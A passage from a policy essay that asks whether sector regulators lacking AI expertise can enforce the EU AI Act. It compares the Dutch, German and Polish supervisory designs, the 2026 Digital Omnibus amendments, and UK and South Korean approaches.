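# Can sector regulators without technical AI expertise supervise AI in their industries?

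## What AI laws ask of food, health and transport authorities

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is a horizontal AI law, meaning that it sets rules for AI in all sectors. The same requirements on training data, human oversight and accuracy apply to makers of software that reads X-rays, AI systems that stop a lift from moving with its doors open, and programs that rank job applicants. Each member state has to name its own authorities to enforce the law, and for products that EU safety law already covers, the default choice is the authority that already polices the product. These sector regulators, each responsible for one industry or product group, know products such as infusion pumps, toys or cable cars, but governments set up few of them to examine software that has learned its behaviour from data. This raises the question of whether they can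 supervise AI without technical AI expertise of their own and, if they cannot, whether the remedy is a single AI authority or a shared pool of experts.

AI laws give some of these authorities much more new work than others. A health inspectorate enforces the EU AI Act directly on medical devices. A vehicle approval authority has little to do under the Act, because AI in cars stays under vehicle law. A food authority's duties under the Act may concern toys and gas cookers rather than food.

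### How the Act sorts AI systems

The Act bans a few practices, including manipulative AI, and requires some disclosures, such as telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which can do many kinds of task and which firms build into many products. Sector regulators are involved mainly through the rules for high-risk AI systems. A system can become high-risk in two ways.

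Under Article 6(1) of the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Section A of Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and if that law also requires an independent body to assess the product. Section A now lists eleven laws, on toys, recreational boats, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, radio equipment, pressure equipment, cableways, personal protective equipment, gas appliances, medical devices and in vitro diagnostics (tests on blood or tissue samples).

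Much depends on what counts as a "safety component", a term the EU narrowed in July 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), the first set of amendments to the Act, excludes AI that serves only user assistance, convenience, performance or quality control unrelated to safety. The term still covers any component whose failure would endanger health or safety, whatever the provider built it for. A provider's description of its product therefore does not settle whether it is a safety component. An authority that doubts the description has to work out what happens when the AI fails, which is partly an engineering question.

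High-risk systems must meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, which cover risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, instructions for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the Omnibus's preamble, these articles are needed in addition to ordinary product law because they address bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness, attacks by third parties and opacity. A pressure equipment inspector knows how a vessel bursts, but the Act now also makes the same inspectorate responsible for a different kind of question, such as whether the data behind an AI pressure control covered the conditions in which vessels burst.

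Section B of Annex I lists the laws on cars, motorcycles, tractors, railways, ships' equipment and civil aviation. AI in these products can be high-risk by the same test, but Article 2(2) exempts it from nearly all of the Act. The remaining provisions mainly instruct the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes detailed rules under the vehicle or aviation laws. The preamble states that sector laws should include those requirements "in due course" but sets no date. The Omnibus also added the instruction to seven more articles of the EU's aviation safety regulation, to close gaps in the first version. Aviation and vehicle authorities therefore supervise AI under their own laws and procedures while they wait for the EU to revise those laws.

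An AI system can also be classed as high-risk because of its use, whatever product it is part of. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A provider that concludes its listed system poses no significant risk must document that assessment and register the system in an EU database, and an authority may ask to see the reasoning. Neither annex includes food law.

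### Who checks a system, and when

Where a product needs an outside check before sale, a notified body does it. This is an independent organisation that the state has approved to assess certain products, and a separate notifying authority vets it. Many notified bodies already certify medical devices or lifts, and the Omnibus lets them assess the AI requirements as well if their vetting under product law covered certain criteria in the Act. They have until late January 2028, 18 months after the amendment's entry into force, to apply for designation under the Act itself. When they apply, they must state which kinds of AI they can assess, using a new list of codes that has separate entries for, among others, systems that work on images, systems that work on text, generative AI and "emerging" types including agentic AI. The Act has no comparable list for the public authorities.

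Some products never go to a notified body (an outside assessor), because product law lets their manufacturers rely on harmonised standards (official European technical standards) instead. Manufacturers keep that option if they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Outside assessment is even rarer for Annex III systems, whose providers assess themselves except in biometrics. The market surveillance authority will therefore be the first outsider to examine most AI systems used in hiring, schooling or benefits.

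A market surveillance authority is the national body that checks products, here AI systems, once they are on the market. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, it can obtain documentation, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties, and it must accept complaints from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. A member state may name one authority or several, but if it names several, one must be the single point of contact.

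The European Commission's AI Office alone enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models. It also supervises certain systems that providers build on their own models, but national authorities supervise AI in products covered by Annex I, even when the provider built it on its own model. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, calls this a hybrid model and reports researchers' concern that enforcement is still mostly decentralised and may therefore be uneven.

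### Ten authorities in the Netherlands

The Dutch plan names ten market surveillance authorities. The state secretary for economic affairs sent it to the lower house of parliament on 20 April 2026, in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026), and opened a public consultation on the bill.

| Authority | Products (Annex I, Section A) | Uses (Annex III) |
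|---|---|---|
| Food and consumer product authority (NVWA) | Toys, gas appliances, consumer machinery, consumer protective equipment | None |
| Health inspectorate (IGJ) | Medical devices, in vitro diagnostics | None |
| Transport inspectorate (ILT) | Recreational craft, cableways | Critical infrastructure, divided with the RDI |
| Labour inspectorate (NLA) | Lifts, pressure equipment, explosion-proof equipment, professional machinery and protective equipment | None |
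| Digital infrastructure inspectorate (RDI) | Radio equipment | Critical infrastructure, divided with the ILT |
| Data protection authority (AP) | None | Biometrics, education, employment, public benefits and services, emergency services and triage, law enforcement, migration, democratic processes; credit scoring and insurance pricing outside the financial sector |
| Financial markets authority (AFM) and central bank (DNB) | None | Credit scoring and insurance pricing by financial firms |
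| Procurator general at the Supreme Court, and the president of the Council of State's judicial division | None | AI in the courts |

The data protection authority also enforces the bans on certain AI practices and the transparency rules, except for financial firms, which answer to their usual supervisors.

For products, the cabinet followed the Act's default, so companies keep the inspectorate they know and no product has two supervisors. For most Annex III uses, it preferred to let one authority accumulate the knowledge. It reasoned that no existing authority covers all of AI in recruitment, for example, and that giving each area to a different sector regulator would mean widening that regulator's mandate and having it build new expertise in AI and market surveillance.

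The product inspectorates, the NVWA and the IGJ, already know market surveillance, but the allocation of supervision does not give them AI expertise. To address this, the cabinet wants the RDI and the AP to promote a uniform reading of the Act, share good practice and make joint investigations possible. The cabinet also acknowledges that the AP will need to know the setting in which a system operates, so its letter foresees cooperation agreements between the AP and the sector regulators.

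The Dutch health inspectorate supervises diagnostic software that counts as a medical device, while the data protection authority supervises systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, which are an Annex III use. Some triage software will plausibly fall into both categories. Under the Omnibus, the provider then follows the medical device assessment procedure, but that rule leaves open which authority takes the lead afterwards. In transport, the list leaves out the RDW, the agency that approves vehicles for Dutch roads. A self-driving car is a Section B product, so the RDW will deal with AI only through vehicle law.

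Funding was still unsettled in April, when the ten authorities were estimating costs and feasibility. The cabinet describes most of the work as new tasks, which may need extra funds or a reallocation of existing ones. The bill can go to parliament only when it is fully funded, and the cabinet accepted that the Dutch law would come later than the Act prescribes. Companies' obligations still apply directly, so for a time they may bind firms that no Dutch authority has formal power to inspect.

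### New dates, and two ways back to sector law

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, 2026). It moved the start of the high-risk rules for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legislators' main reasons were delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national supervision.

The delay also reduces the number of systems that authorities will supervise under the Act's high-risk rules. The rules cover a system already on the market by the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the preamble of the Omnibus, if a single unit was lawfully sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are treated the same way. A medical device with an AI component first sold in July 2028 can therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years, though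 medical device law still applies to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act, which exempts robot lawnmowers and factory robots in the same way as cars and aircraft. The Dutch table predates this change, and the cabinet had said it would work the amendments into its bill where needed. Machinery inspectors should still face much the same technical questions, because the Commission must add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the Act and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents (malfunctions that lead to death, serious harm, major disruption or a breach of fundamental rights). Those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery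 standards for AI exist, manufacturers may rely on the standards written for the AI Act.

For the eleven laws left in Section A, a new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit particular requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the Act where a sector law already provides equivalent or higher protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. Medical devices are an obvious candidate because their law already requires risk management and a quality system. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the systems, requirements and conditions. The adopted text makes these decisions delegated acts, which either Parliament or the Council can block within three months, although the Council of the EU's press announcement of the law, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls them implementing acts.

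Both changes favour sector law, and each has a drawback for the authorities. Under the machinery solution, an inspector works from one rulebook, but its AI requirements may diverge from those for toys or lifts as the Commission revises each separately. Under Article 2(13), the inspector works from the AI Act with some requirements removed, and has to know for each type of product which requirement comes from which law. The legislators evidently saw the difficulty, because they also ordered guidelines on applying the two sets of rules together, due by 1 August 2027.

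### The staff the Act requires

Article 70(3) of the Act requires member states to give their authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources. The Omnibus left this provision unchanged, and the European Commission's *Article 70* reproduces it in the current consolidated text. Authorities must have enough staff "permanently available" whose expertise includes "an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data and data computing", along with data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and law. States must review these needs every year and report to the Commission every two years on whether resources are adequate.

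Read strictly, Article 70 means that an authority without AI expertise does not meet the legal standard, whether it is a food inspectorate or a telecoms regulator. But the Act gives no figure for "enough" staff. It requires them to be permanently available, which arguably differs from being on the authority's own payroll, so a government could try to satisfy the rule with experts shared by several inspectorates. The rule also binds only authorities designated under the Act. Article 70 is not among the provisions that apply to Section B products, so an authority that deals only with cars, aircraft or, since July, machinery supervises AI without this staffing requirement.

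### How far governments have got

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities. On 17 June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a public guide to the Act, counted nine that had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Twelve had made partial progress, with a bill, an announcement or a single appointment. Six had named no authority: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece.

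Other counts differ because they measure different things. Cullen International's *Status of national AI laws across Europe* (2026), also from June, found a national AI law in force in only four of the 21 states it surveyed. But a state can designate authorities without such a law, as Ireland did by statutory instrument and Hungary by government decree. The Commission's list of contact points had eight entries in the spring, three of them provisional, and left out Denmark and Finland, whose laws were already in force.

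*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), published on 1 September by the Irish research centre ADAPT, is the newest mapping of the Act's enforcement bodies. It covers the 27 member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and finds 72 bodies with a role under the Act. Two thirds of the countries spread supervision over existing authorities, and about a quarter concentrate it in one main body. These proportions are only a rough guide. Cabas Arráiz classes the Netherlands as centralised under its data protection authority, although a cabinet plan provides for ten authorities. Austria and Belgium are also classed as centralised, though neither had appointed a market surveillance authority by June.

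Even so, countries clearly prefer existing authorities. Ireland designated 15 of them. Finland's include its energy authority, its transport and communications agency and its medicines agency. Cyprus instead gave every role to its communications commissioner, while Poland's bill creates a new commission for AI. In April, Cullen International (2026) found that nine countries, including Germany and Sweden, had given or planned to give enforcement powers to their telecoms regulators. Those agencies have technical staff but no particular knowledge of hospitals or food, so countries face the same choice between sector knowledge and AI knowledge when they pick a coordinating authority.

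### Laws outside the EU

South Korea's AI Basic Act, the other notable national law covering AI across sectors, took effect on 22 January 2026 and puts most supervision in a single ministry, the Ministry of Science and ICT. Its "high-impact AI" category, the closest to the EU's high-risk systems, covers uses in fields including energy, drinking water, healthcare, medical devices, transport, hiring and lending. Firms that offer such systems must manage risks, explain results as far as technically possible, protect users and keep a human in charge. The ministry can investigate and order corrections, but fines are capped at 30 million won, roughly 20,000 dollars, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. A firm that has taken equivalent measures under another statute counts as having complied, similar to the rule in the EU's new Article 2(13).

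The United Kingdom has no AI law that covers all sectors and relies on its existing regulators to apply a set of common principles within their own powers. The United States has no such federal law either, so agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration supervise AI under the product and safety laws they already enforce.

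## The case for leaving AI to the regulators who know the sector

The fullest defence of supervision by existing regulators is the UK government's 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. In it, ministers declined to create an AI regulator and asked existing regulators to apply five common principles in their own fields. The Dutch cabinet and the German federal government make much the same case, but mainly for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

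The argument starts from the claim that the harm an AI system can do depends on its use. British ministers pointed out that a chatbot that summarises a long article carries very different risks from the same technology giving medical advice, and concluded that rules should apply to the use, not the technology. Dutch supervisors had come to a similar view by 2023. Their final recommendations, which the cabinet largely adopted, are in *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (2024), by the data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, AP) and the digital infrastructure inspectorate (Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur, RDI). They reasoned that the AI Act mostly adds to existing rules, so supervisors have to judge an AI system in the context where people use it.

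If that is right, the authority that knows the setting in which AI is used starts with an advantage. A health inspectorate that has collected incident reports on infusion pumps for years knows roughly how often pumps without AI fail, which manufacturers are slow to fix faults, and how nurses work around an alarm that sounds too often. An AI specialist without this knowledge has no baseline for judging whether a pump with AI is worse.

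Sector knowledge also matters when an authority intervenes. The Dutch supervisors imagined an AI system that nearly every secondary school uses to assess pupils and that turns out to discriminate. The AI authority could order a recall, but schools would then lose their means of assessment, perhaps in the middle of the year. The supervisors therefore wanted the education inspectorate to help shape the intervention.

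Existing regulators also already have powers over some uses of AI. The Dutch government (2026) noted that its consumer and markets authority can act against algorithms that mislead consumers, and that the RDI can supervise algorithms that keep telecoms networks stable. Supporters of this approach argue that a second supervisor, with its own inspections and document requests, would duplicate this work at the firms' expense.

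### One authority for one product

By default, the authority that enforces a product's safety law also enforces the AI rules for it. A state may depart from this if it gives reasons, but the Dutch cabinet saw no reason to do so.

The German government's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a bill that went to the Bundestag in March, follows the same rule. Paragraph 2(2) assigns AI supervision to whichever federal or state authority already supervises the product. The government argued that any other arrangement would create parallel structures that harm companies. If the EU later passes relevant laws for other harmonised products, the authorities under those laws would automatically take on AI Act supervision too. The explanatory text mentions motor vehicles as a possible case.

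The benefit of a single supervisor is easiest to see where sector rules and AI rules conflict. Suppose a device inspectorate accepts a ventilator because clinicians can override its settings, while an AI authority finds the human oversight inadequate and orders the maker to withdraw the device. The manufacturer then faces contradictory decisions, and hospitals may lose a machine they need. A single authority would have to weigh both points in one decision. The Dutch supervisors made this argument most firmly about finance, where the Act treats some of its requirements as met if a firm complies with financial law. They thought the two regimes could be applied together properly only if the same authority enforced both.

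The principle does not settle every case, because a product can cause harm in another authority's field. The supervisors gave the example of a professional machine used in food production. The labour inspectorate supervises the machine, but if its AI fails and makes food unsafe, the food authority is involved too, and the supervisors could not yet say which of the two would be responsible. They proposed that the RDI supervise systems that span several domains and receive the legal power to do so. The July amendments have since removed machinery from the Act's direct scope, but the same question can arise under machinery law. Even when one authority enforces the AI rules for a product, others may enforce other laws that apply to it, as the data protection authority does when a connected medical device processes patient data.

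### How common the choice is

Most EU governments that have chosen a model have spread supervision over several bodies. In *Building a centralised national AI authority* (2026), the think tank interface found that 17 of the 19 EU states that had designated authorities or proposed a model by early 2026 had a dispersed one. The number of market surveillance authorities ranged from two each in Germany and Hungary, through seven in Spain and eleven in Sweden, to thirteen each in Ireland and Latvia and a planned fourteen in France. Only Poland and Lithuania had opted for a single authority, in Lithuania's case the communications regulator, and Cyprus would now be a third.

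The number of authorities is a poor measure of how much AI sector regulators will supervise. Germany is counted as having two, presumably the federal network agency and the financial supervisor, which its bill names. But the bill also gives AI supervision to every existing product authority without listing them, and counting those makes Germany's system one of the more dispersed. The Netherlands has ten authorities, but one of them, the AP, would cover most of the listed high-risk uses.

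The count also doesn't show that governments weighed the options and found sector supervision better. For products, they were following the Act's default. Germany considered a central authority for all AI systems, possibly based on a treaty between the federation and the states, but rejected it mainly because there was no time to set one up before the deadline. In *Emerging models of national competent authorities under the EU AI Act*, Parisini and Dervishaj (2025) sorted the early national plans by how centralised they were, whether they relied on new or existing bodies, and whether oversight was by sector or across sectors. They cautioned that they had worked mainly from formal documents rather than evidence of how the models operate. That evidence is still missing because few authorities have begun to enforce the Act.

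### Britain's regulator-led approach

Britain is a useful test because its regulators supervise AI without a dedicated AI law. The government's five principles of 2023 cover safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the right to contest a decision. Ministers did not initially give them legal force, but expected to require regulators by law to take them into account unless monitoring showed that the approach worked without such a duty. They also admitted weaknesses. Firms had complained that a patchwork of legal requirements caused uncertainty and inconsistency, and many respondents wanted more central coordination than the government had first proposed. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) described one planned remedy, a "Central Risk Function" in government to catch risks that no single regulator might otherwise cover.

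The Labour government that took office in 2024 kept the approach but changed its emphasis. A technology minister, Baroness Lloyd, told Parliament in November 2025 that "we regulate on a context-specific approach". But according to *AI regulation in the UK*, an early 2026 review by the law firm Bird & Bird, the white paper envisaged regulators using their enforcement powers on AI, whereas Labour's action plan encourages them to promote AI innovation in their sectors.

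The regulators' record up to that point is mixed. Ofcom, the communications regulator, fined the operator of an AI "nudification" site under the Online Safety Act for failing to check users' ages. Its existing powers were enough because the breach fitted a rule that Ofcom could enforce without examining the model. The competition authority had less success with its merger powers. It opened five inquiries into partnerships between large technology firms and AI developers, and found in four that it lacked jurisdiction. Amazon's deal with Anthropic, for instance, met neither the turnover test nor the share-of-supply test, although Bird & Bird think a test introduced later might have covered it.

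The financial and energy regulators had taken no enforcement action on AI. The head of the Financial Conduct Authority had said it would step in only over "egregious failures that are not dealt with", so the lack of cases may reflect policy. It may equally mean that the regulators cannot see the problems, and the published record is not enough to tell which.

The government hedged its position during 2026. In September a spokesperson conceded that ministers should not assume the existing framework "will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). In October the government tabled a clause giving it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). A dedicated AI law is to wait for international agreement (Business Quarter, *Britain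 prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, defended sector-based oversight and called mandatory independent checks before release "counter-productive" (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*). He worried that extra rules would make it harder to obtain the advanced American systems on which Britain depends, an argument about access rather than about who supervises best.

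The October clause is somewhat at odds with the claim that harm depends on use. If regulators of particular uses could catch every important problem, the government would have little reason to inspect developers itself.

### Faults that look normal

The case for sector supervision relies on AI faults showing up as ordinary product faults. A regulator that knows the normal failure rate will notice when a product exceeds it, but an AI system can fail badly while staying within that rate.

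In an invented example, a diagnostic program misses 2 per cent of tumours, the same as the software it replaces, so its overall record looks normal. But in a group that makes up 5 per cent of patients with tumours, it misses 12 per cent, six times the overall rate, while for everyone else it misses only about 1.5 per cent. Incident reports may not reveal the difference either, because a doctor who sees one missed tumour can't tell that it is part of a pattern.

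I don't think this defeats the argument. A medicines regulator is used to asking whether a drug works in older patients, and it can ask the same of software. But it needs to know which breakdowns of the results to request, whether the test data included enough patients from each group, and whether the results still hold after the software is updated. An authority that has only inspected mechanical products may not think to ask about these things.

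A model shared across sectors is harder for a sector regulator to supervise. If the same general-purpose model is used in hospital software, a toy and a benefits office's letter-writing tool, one defect can produce a handful of odd incidents in each place, and none of the three regulators has enough cases to suspect a common cause. Bird & Bird makes a similar point about Britain, where models used in every sector complicate the work of regulators responsible for only one.

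### Uses that belong to no sector

The argument also barely addresses uses with no sector regulator, as its supporters have conceded. The Dutch supervisors held workshops to go through each category of high-risk use listed in the Act. They found that sector inspectorates have a good view of what happens in schools, workplaces and government offices. But supervision under the Act also has to reach the companies that supply the software, and many of those are outside the sector. The education inspectorate, for example, has no established relationship with a firm that sells grading software to schools. Inspectorates would also have needed expertise in fundamental rights well beyond their own field. The supervisors concluded that the nearest sector regulator was the wrong choice for most of these uses, and the cabinet assigned those uses to the AP. In Germany, the federal network agency supervises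 uses that have no existing supervisory structure.

An audit of companies that develop or provide AI recruitment tools, by Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, shows what can go unseen in such areas. Some tools let recruiters filter candidates by protected characteristics, or inferred candidates' gender and ethnicity without their knowledge. Others had scraped millions of profiles from job sites and social media. Rejected applicants would hardly have known to complain, so a supervisor waiting for reports of faulty products would have received none. The office made about 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them. The regulator supervised these companies successfully under existing law, but its expertise was in data, not recruitment.

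### Which skill is easier to add

Supporters of sector supervision can reply that it is easier to teach a sector regulator about AI than to teach an AI body about a sector. The Dutch advice is based on this assumption. Under it, each product authority should know enough about AI to judge its effects in its own field, and should be able to turn to the RDI for specialist questions where building deep expertise would be inefficient. An AI authority would have to learn about lifts, diagnostics, toys and cableways at once. Interface acknowledges that a new body has to build such knowledge from the ground up, and cites Norway, where the loss of expertise from having the same examiners supervise banks and insurers outweighed the gain in consistency.

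The German government's reasoning weakens the reply. It expects a shortage of AI specialists and warns that if several authorities share supervision, they will compete for the same few people and each build up expertise separately. It used this argument to keep sensitive uses, such as law enforcement and migration, away from the data protection commissioner. But the argument applies equally to the many product authorities that the same bill puts in charge of AI. The government also expects its central experts to need outside help at first, because staff often know AI broadly but lack depth in particular areas. The main shortage may be of people who understand both the model and the machine, and neither arrangement produces them automatically.

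Researchers could test the case for sector supervision by planting defects in a medical device's technical file, such as training data with no elderly patients. They would give the file to device inspectors who had taken a short AI course and to AI specialists who had received a short briefing on the device. The case would be stronger if the inspectors found as many defects as the specialists and were better at judging which ones endangered patients.

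Enforcement records would eventually provide a tougher test, because the same device is often sold in many EU countries. Once a defect is known, it should be possible to compare how soon Poland's single commission and the sector authorities elsewhere noticed it, and whether their orders fixed it. If inspectorates advertise AI posts for years without filling them, that would also show that AI skill is hard to add, whatever the experiment finds. The Act's high-risk rules for products do not start until August 2028, so for now the closest evidence is how regulators have handled AI under their older laws.

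## The case for one specialist AI authority

A central AI authority is a single body that supervises AI in all or nearly all of a country's sectors. The main argument for one is that AI specialists are scarce. Poland's digital ministry, which designed such an authority, argued that the country had too few specialists for each sector regulator to build its own AI team, and that the regulators would bid against each other for the same people. According to interface, the ministry concluded that one specialised body would cost less than training every existing regulator in AI.

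Spreading AI specialists across many regulators creates problems beyond the cost of salaries. Suppose a country can recruit thirty people able to test AI systems and divides them among fifteen authorities, as many as Ireland has designated, so that each gets two. Two people are unlikely to be good at medical images, language models and cybersecurity, and when one resigns, the authority loses half its AI testing staff. The cableway inspectorate's pair may wait a year for a first AI case while the data protection authority's pair has a backlog. A single body could let the thirty specialise and assign them where the cases are.

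One authority would also receive every report about a general-purpose model used in several sectors, so it could spot a common defect that separate regulators might miss. It could interpret the Act consistently for products as different as lifts and hiring software. Interface points to another advantage in Brussels, where each country has one representative on the European AI Board, the forum in which national authorities coordinate. A single authority can take a position there without first negotiating it among a dozen agencies.

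Concentrating AI expertise in one authority would not remove all competition for staff, since technology companies can still outbid it. Sector regulators would still need enough AI knowledge to recognise relevant cases and refer them to the authority.

### How Poland's agency became a commission

The Polish digital ministry's draft of September 2025 proposed an independent Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence, with its own bureau for daily work. The finance ministry objected that the AI Act did not require a new body with its own budget. It first suggested a unit inside the digital ministry, then a commission inside the telecoms regulator. The digital ministry put two versions to a government committee, one with an independent bureau and one in which ministry staff would serve the commission. In February 2026 the government chose the cheaper version, which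 cut the planned ten-year budget by 38 per cent and the staffing target from 100 to 70. A late change also moved control of those staff from the commission's chair to the ministry's director general, who only has to cooperate with the chair.

Poland's parliament passed the law on 3 July 2026, and President Karol Nawrocki signed it three weeks later, according to Polskie Radio's *Poland to launch AI testing 'sandbox'* (2026). The published text, Dziennik Ustaw's *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), keeps the February compromise. The commission is the market surveillance authority for AI and the country's single contact point. The digital ministry provides its office, and the commission may authorise ministry staff to act in its name, but only the commission can rule on breaches.

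The law protects the commission's independence. The lower house, the Sejm, appoints the chair for five years with the Senate's consent, and can dismiss the chair only on listed grounds such as a criminal conviction or a conflict of interest. Ministry staff are legally independent when they work for the commission. But if the commission lacks the expert staff that the AI Act requires, the digital minister must act. The ministry therefore controls the supply of specialists to a commission that was created because specialists are scarce.

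Most of the law applied from 11 August, but Digital Policy Alert's *Poland* (2026) notes that the provisions on inspections, enforcement proceedings and penalties were to start later. On 18 September the Sejm appointed Pamela Krzypkowska as the first chair of the commission, known by its Polish initials as KRiBSI. By early November it had held its first meeting, opened online services and begun recruiting an advisory council.

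*Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (Rzeczpospolita, 2026) reported that Krzypkowska said at her Senate hearing that the first inspections would cover systems that assess emotions at work, "undressing" apps and tools that generate child sexual abuse images. The AI Act bans these practices. A central authority can look for them, while an inspectorate for lifts or medical devices would have no reason to. It is too early to judge whether the commission will do this well.

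### Lithuania and Germany

Lithuania made its communications regulator the sole AI authority, an approach similar to what the Polish finance ministry had proposed. Using an existing regulator avoids the cost and delay of building a new office, and the regulator already knows how to run an investigation. It still has to learn about medical devices and hiring, as a new body would.

In Germany, the Bundesrat (2026), which represents the sixteen state governments, asked on 27 March that the federal network agency also supervise AI in products. The Bundesrat called the principle of "one authority, one product" misplaced in this case because the government's bill would create parallel structures at federal and state level. It also warned that if the federal government and every state had to build the same highly specialised expertise, recruitment would become harder and practice would diverge.

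Its best example was tax software. German states develop it jointly, with one state writing a program that all the others use. Under the bill, up to sixteen authorities could assess the same AI system and reach different conclusions. The Bundesrat proposed that the authority responsible for the developing state assess it once for all the states. This would put each case before one authority without changing the institutions, so it would be cheaper than a central authority.

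The states had their own interest, since they run and pay for most product inspection. The federal government estimated that the bill would cost states and local governments about 33 million euros more a year, while Poland expected to spend roughly 6 million on its commission and the ministry unit. The figures are not directly comparable, because Germany is much larger and its states would also have to supervise their own public bodies. The Bundesrat did not want one authority to supervise AI in every sector. For banks, it asked the government to strengthen the role of the financial supervisor, BaFin, and to consider having it supervise all of a bank's AI systems, including those used for recruitment.

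The federal government replied in the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026). It had cited lack of time in the bill, but now objected on principle. It argued that the risk of an AI system cannot be judged apart from the machine, medical device or toy that contains it, so one authority should assess both. It also argued that companies should keep the contact point they know, as the industries concerned had widely requested. A support centre at the network agency would provide AI expertise to product authorities that lacked it.

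German constitutional law was a further obstacle. The government said that the network agency could advise state authorities but not decide for them, because the constitution forbids mixing federal and state administration in this way. It also had serious constitutional doubts about a federal body supervising AI in state offices. It agreed to look into the tax proposal and treaties through which states could hand their AI supervision to a federal authority. Lack of time is now a weaker reason, since the EU has postponed the high-risk rules.

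### Proposals for a general regulator

Before the EU's AI Act, the American lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a general regulator for algorithms, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). The agency would classify algorithms, set standards for them, and keep some off the market until their developers had shown them to be safe and effective. This role is more demanding than that of an EU market surveillance authority, which mostly checks systems already on sale. The agency would need specialists to evaluate the evidence for every product awaiting approval, and a shortage of them would delay those products.

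In September 2026 a group of experts proposed a European digital agency to make the EU's current digital rules work in practice, as Euronews reported in *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026). Poland's design stops regulators within one country from competing for staff, but the 27 member states still recruit partly from the same people. An EU agency could pool specialists across borders, as the AI Office already does for general-purpose models, but it would be further from the hospitals, schools and factories where most high-risk systems operate.

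### What merged financial supervisors showed

No country has run a central AI authority for long enough to test the idea. The nearest comparison is financial supervision, where several countries merged separate authorities for banks, insurers and securities firms. In a 2000 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Abrams and Taylor argued, as interface reports, that a merged supervisor can use scarce specialists more efficiently, because the public sector always struggles to keep people whose skills are in demand elsewhere. Poland's reasoning is very similar, but this is an argument about how organisations work, without a measurement of how much better merged authorities supervise.

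Norway lost expertise when its examiners covered both banks and insurers, but this is stronger evidence against generalist examiners than against merged authorities. A single supervisor can have separate banking and insurance departments that share lawyers, data experts and a director. Norway still has one financial supervisor. By the same reasoning, an AI authority would need separate teams for medical devices, hiring tools and other areas, which would reduce the saving from merging. An authority with 70 staff cannot give a full team to every area that the Act covers.

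Britain merged its financial regulators into the Financial Services Authority (FSA) from 1997. After the banking crisis of 2007 to 2009, Parliament abolished the FSA and in 2013 divided its work between two main bodies. The Prudential Regulation Authority checks whether banks and insurers are financially sound, and the Financial Conduct Authority checks how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The crisis also hit countries with separate regulators, so the FSA's failure does not prove that merging was a mistake. The way Britain divided the work is more informative, because it kept supervision of banks' and insurers' soundness in one body and gave another body the conduct work that had competed with it for the FSA's attention.

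Poland's commission also has tasks that may conflict, because the law requires it both to enforce the AI Act and to support the competitiveness of the economy and the development of AI. Krzypkowska told the Senate hearing that innovation and safety are not a zero-sum game. That is often true, but the tasks conflict when a promising Polish company sells a system that the commission ought to withdraw.

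A bank and an insurer also have far more in common than a lift and a recruitment program. They hold similar assets, often belong to the same group and employ people with similar training. Merging their supervisors therefore probably loses less sector knowledge than merging AI supervision across the economy would, so the financial evidence may overstate the case for an AI authority.

### Shallow knowledge, failure and capture

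The most common objection is that one authority will know every sector a little and none of them well. The interface study *The AI Act's enforcement gap* (Króliński, 2026) says that Poland's model places "an extraordinary burden on a single body", which has to understand healthcare, finance, education and policing at once. The Polish law partly reflects this concern, since it obliges the commission to cooperate with a long list of other bodies, including the medicines and medical devices office. That office still applies medical device law, so the maker of a diagnostic program has one supervisor for the device and another for its AI. The German government wanted to avoid this arrangement.

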